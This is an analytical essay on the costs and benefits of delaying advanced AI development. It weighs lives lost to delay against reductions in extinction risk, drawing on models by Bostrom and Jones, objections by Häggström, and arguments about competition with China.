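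More specific proposals followed in November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree to limit how capable their models become until researchers can monitor them better. He did not say where the first limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the principles he wants Congress to make law, including mandatory testing and independent assessors inside the companies. He also wants a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help build its successor, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.

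These delays are short. The philosophical and economic arguments mostly concern delays of a year or more, but the same calculation applies to both.

### The price of a year

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives figures for the number of lives lost to a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78% of 8 billion. He assumes that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A one-year delay would therefore mean about 56 million more deaths, or 0.7% of the people now alive.

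Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses in expectation if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points (56 million / 8 billion = 0.007).

| Delay | Deaths that AI would have prevented | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 6.5 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| 90 days | 14 million | 0.17 points |
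| One year | 56 million | 0.7 points |
| Five years | 280 million | 3.5 points |

Even the six-week delay needs a risk reduction of about 1 in 1,200 to break even, which is far from minuscule. But the cost of delay is less certain than the programme's 8 million lives, because AI would save the people who die during the delay only if it went well and produced the medicine. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the break-even reduction for a one-year delay falls to about 0.63 percentage points. If a successful AI also has only an even chance of curing most diseases, the break-even reduction falls to about 0.32 points.

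One company's delay also differs from a delay by everyone. If Anthropic waits six weeks and a competitor builds the same thing in the meantime, nobody dies of the delay because the cures still arrive on time. But the competitor's model may be just as dangerous, so Anthropic's delay may not lower the risk much.

The calculation counts the death of a 90-year-old the same as the death of a child. This is reasonable if the cure would give each of them another 1,400 years. If medicine developed by AI added only a few years to a normal lifespan, the delay would do far less harm, since most people who die in any year are old.

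### How much risk is a year worth?

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how much risk to accept to avoid a delay. In an online debate about whether to hurry, one participant said he would accept roughly a 0.1% existential risk to avoid a year's delay. He chose that figure mostly because he feared that a war, a pandemic or another upheaval during the delay would leave the world less able to manage AI. He put the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year, and assumed that the United States was already acting strongly against the danger. If deaths were the only harm from waiting, he would accept only 0.002%, which is 350 times lower than 0.7%, because he cares mainly about humanity's long-run future.

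Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AI a year earlier, and guessed that societies would endorse about 0.01%. An opponent of delay thought common sense put the acceptable risk closer to 1%, and pointed out that people spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. The reply was that they also spend little on preventing ageing.

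Bostrom's earlier work implies a much lower rate. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he claimed that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for one billion, a one-point better chance of that future is worth 10 million years of it, and a delay loses only the years at the start.

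| Basis | Risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Present lives only, if AI would end most deaths | 0.7%, or 1 in 140 |
| Participant's overall view, including upheavals | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Guess at what societies would endorse | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| Participant's view if deaths were the only cost | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |
| Bostrom's 2003 claim | less than 1 in a billion |

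All the rates from the debate are above Lewis's threshold of one in a million, so demanding a year's delay at any of them would not be asking for a sacrifice based on a minuscule probability. The rate implied by the 2003 claim is a thousandth of that threshold.

Annual rates can also mislead, because a small yearly risk adds up. A society that accepted a 1% chance of extinction every year would have a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% chance of dying out within a century. At 0.1% a year, the figure is about 10%. This is a strong objection to living with a danger that lasts as long as the benefits do, but a weaker one to launching a superintelligence early if the danger comes only once, at the launch. Someone who accepts 0.7 points of risk for each of five years accepts 3.5 points altogether. They would face the 63% only if they made the same bargain with one new technology after another.

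### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like operating on a patient with severe heart disease than like playing Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. The patient may die on the table, but without the operation he will die anyway. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, since ageing will kill them if nothing else does.

He first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, or 1,400 if the launch succeeds. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

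(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. The argument doesn't need such long lives. If success added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, it would still justify a risk of up to 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that safety work lowers the risk by a steady proportion each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk saves more people than die in the meantime. In his model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

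(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the present death rate, m₁ the death rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With no safety progress, r is zero and the formula gives the same 97%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and people should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%, after a wait of eight months.

However, Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, because someone who faces that risk every year can expect to live 40 more years. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 0.78% of humanity dies each year, which is less than a third of 2.5%. Most people face a low risk now and a high one later, but his model spreads the later risk evenly over their remaining years. It therefore greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Using 0.78% in the same formula lowers the launch point in this example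 from 18.6% to 6.3% and lengthens the best delay from eight months to 11 years.

| Initial risk and rate of safety progress | Best delay with Bostrom's death rate | Best delay with the present death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by a tenth a year | none | none |
| 5%, halving every year | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20%, falling by a tenth a year | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20%, halving every year | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
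| 50%, halving every year | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |

(The 11-year figure is slightly too high, because people now alive will age during the delay and their death rate will rise.) The correction weakens Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest. But it doesn't overturn his approach, and it changes nothing when the risk is 5% and progress is slow.

Several refinements to the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the basic model gives a delay of 9.4 years. This rises to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year, then falls to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. Allowing for the diminishing value of extra years of life raises it to 8.4. Bostrom also notes that people could wait much longer if ordinary medicine could slow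 ageing.

He thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before anyone has a superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how a superintelligence will behave. Once they have one, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for some months and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that stage fast and then wait a few months or years before general use. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

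### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with wealth. In his first model, people can run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has some chance each year, δ, of killing everyone. They should keep it running as long as

δ × v < g,

where g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. An American consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, so v is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, the risk costs 6% of a year's consumption while the growth is worth 10%, so people should run the AI. If δ is 2%, the risk costs 12% and they should switch it off immediately.

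As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At a risk of 1% a year, they should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how they value wealth. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If well-being approaches a ceiling, it can be right to stop much earlier. With one standard function of that kind, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

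Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for different benefits. The two right-hand columns use bounded utility, and in the last one the value of extra consumption falls faster.

| What AI brings if it goes well | Almost logarithmic utility | Bounded utility | Bounded, with a faster fall |
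|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

If well-being has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk, because it gives people more life, which is what extinction would take away.

These figures compare having AI now with never having it, and Jones allows that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered. His bounded function can also be used to estimate the loss from waiting. In the middle column, a year of life today is worth 6 units and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7, so each person loses 1 unit if that wealth arrives a year later. Someone with 40 years ahead of them would lose about 280 units in an extinction. If AI brings only wealth, a year's delay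 is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.36 percentage points. Someone could accept a 7% risk if the alternative were never having AI, and still choose to wait a year if that would lower the risk to 6%.

Jones also considers what happens if future generations count almost as much as people now alive. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because so many future lives are at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because longer lives permanently increase the population, and a planner who adds up well-being will accept a high risk of extinction for that. This result again depends on the choice being between building AI now and never building it. If the alternative is to build AI a year later, nearly all future people would still enjoy the longer lives, so the delay would do them very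 little harm compared with extinction, which would prevent them from ever living.

### Who gets to decide

The mathematician Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper, as he writes in *Full speed ahead!* He objects first that it counts only people alive today, although Bostrom helped make the case for counting future generations. Bostrom says he is examining one perspective and leaving the other for later work. Häggström replies that choosing what to publish first is also a decision, and that the disclaimer lets Bostrom recommend haste while denying that he has done so.

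That seems too harsh on a paper whose subtitle states its limits. The earlier counts of present lives also left out future people, which weakened the case for costly precautions. But leaving them out matters more for a delay than for the programme. The programme passes the test by a factor of ten without them, so including them only strengthens the case. A year's delay may be close to breaking even, and then the decision can depend on whether future people count at all.

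Häggström's second objection is that people care about more than how long and how pleasantly they live. Many want their children to grow up, or want humanity to continue after they die. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd and certainly wouldn't answer 95%. He may be right about the response, but we can't infer from it how people would choose if they believed the offer was real, and patients with fatal diseases do accept dangerous operations.

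His third objection concerns consent, where the comparison with surgery is weak. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, whereas launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban.

People's interests also differ by more than an average suggests. An American in their thirties has about a 0.25% chance of dying in a given year, and an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance. If a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, it improves the younger person's chance of living to see a cure and worsens the older person's. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor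 have less to lose and less time to wait.

His model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of humanity, and he notes in a footnote that the probability may be read this way. Very few people would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Jones's planner also equates a risk to everyone with a sure loss of some, but Jones remarks that many people reject this equivalence and might therefore accept less risk.

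### Does waiting lower the risk?

The opponent of delay in the online debate doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. If he is right, people now alive would die for nothing. His case did not rest on indifference to extinction. He also argued that delaying AI differs from delaying an asteroid, which does only harm, because it postpones whatever good AI would do.

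The participant with the 0.1% rate disagreed mainly about this point. He thought that a delay of five years or less could halve the risk, because it would allow much more safety work. If the risk is 20%, halving it saves ten percentage points, while five years of delay lose at most 3.5, so the delay is easily justified even counting only people alive today. If the risk is 5%, halving it saves 2.5 points, which is slightly less than the maximum loss. If the sceptical forecasters described earlier are right and the risk is only 0.12%, even removing all of it would justify a delay of only about two months.

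So this disagreement is mostly about evidence. Both men could keep their values and change their minds about delay if they learned how quickly safety research reduces the danger. There is little evidence about that rate, and Bostrom's tables show that the length of delay worth accepting depends heavily on it. In his basic model, a 20% risk justifies no delay if it falls by 1% a year, but a delay of two and a half years if it halves every year.

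A delay might also raise the risk. Bostrom lists ways in which it could do so:

- It might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects.
- Computer hardware might go on improving, so that AI would advance more suddenly when the pause ended.

A delay would also prolong other dangers. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, faster growth can improve the chance of long-run survival even if it raises the risk for a while. A society rich enough to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety should want to get through that stage quickly. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered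 pandemics, or about 0.03% a year combined. (The 5% for nuclear war given earlier is higher because it includes wars that humanity would survive.) If a successful AI would end both dangers, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.03 percentage points to make humanity safer. That is well below the 0.7 points needed to make up for ordinary deaths, but it applies even to someone who cares only about survival.

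The most common practical worry is that slowing AI development in the US would let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If that is right, slower American progress would slow China too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that Chinese companies would have less advanced technology to steal. The ChinaTalk article concedes that restrictions on American companies would reduce their lead.

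*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that if companies could use only 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself would begin about a year later. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster, and that governments should use it to agree on something more lasting. The plan's benefit therefore depends on how likely the year is to lead to a lasting agreement and how much that agreement would lower the risk. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 20%, and it would lower the risk by five percentage points. The year then lowers the risk by one point, which is enough to justify the delay even if only people alive today count. At a 10% chance, it lowers the risk by half a point, which is not enough unless AI's medical benefits are doubtful or future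 people also count. The agreement might itself delay AI further, which would add to the cost.

### When each side's argument becomes a mugging

The ordinary version of this dispute doesn't depend on a minuscule probability, but either side can turn its argument into a Pascal's mugging by claiming stakes so large that its conclusion holds however small the probability is.

People who want to hurry could attempt a Pascal's mugging by promising longer lives. In Bostrom's first model, people with 40 years left should accept any risk below 1 − 40/L, where L is the life expectancy after success. That limit is 97% if L is 1,400 years and 99.996% if L is a million years. A developer who promised 4 × 10^21 years of life would need only a 10^−20 chance of not killing everyone, and could offset any new doubt about safety by promising even longer lives. Jones finds the same problem with wealth. Under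 logarithmic utility, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result he calls "unappealing". He avoids it with bounded utility, which is one way to refuse a mugger. Bostrom doesn't cap the value of life, but he doesn't need the enormous promise either, since 20 extra years would still justify a substantial risk.

Those who want to wait can make the same argument by counting future generations. If 10^50 lives are at stake, a year's delay that loses 56 million lives saves as many in expectation if it lowers the risk by about 6 × 10^−43. Supporters of delay could claim that much for almost any safety measure, so they would never have to show that the extra year was useful. They could make the argument equally well every year after that. Häggström, who favours caution, sees the danger in such reasoning. In a 2016 book he was already uneasy that politicians might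 take literally Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

At those stakes, the calculation doesn't reliably favour delay. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, which might prevent the vast future that the argument relies on. A one in a trillion chance of losing that future would outweigh a 10^−20 reduction in the risk of extinction by a factor of 100 million. Nobody can estimate either probability well enough to know which is larger, so we can't use the astronomical version of the argument to decide whether to wait.
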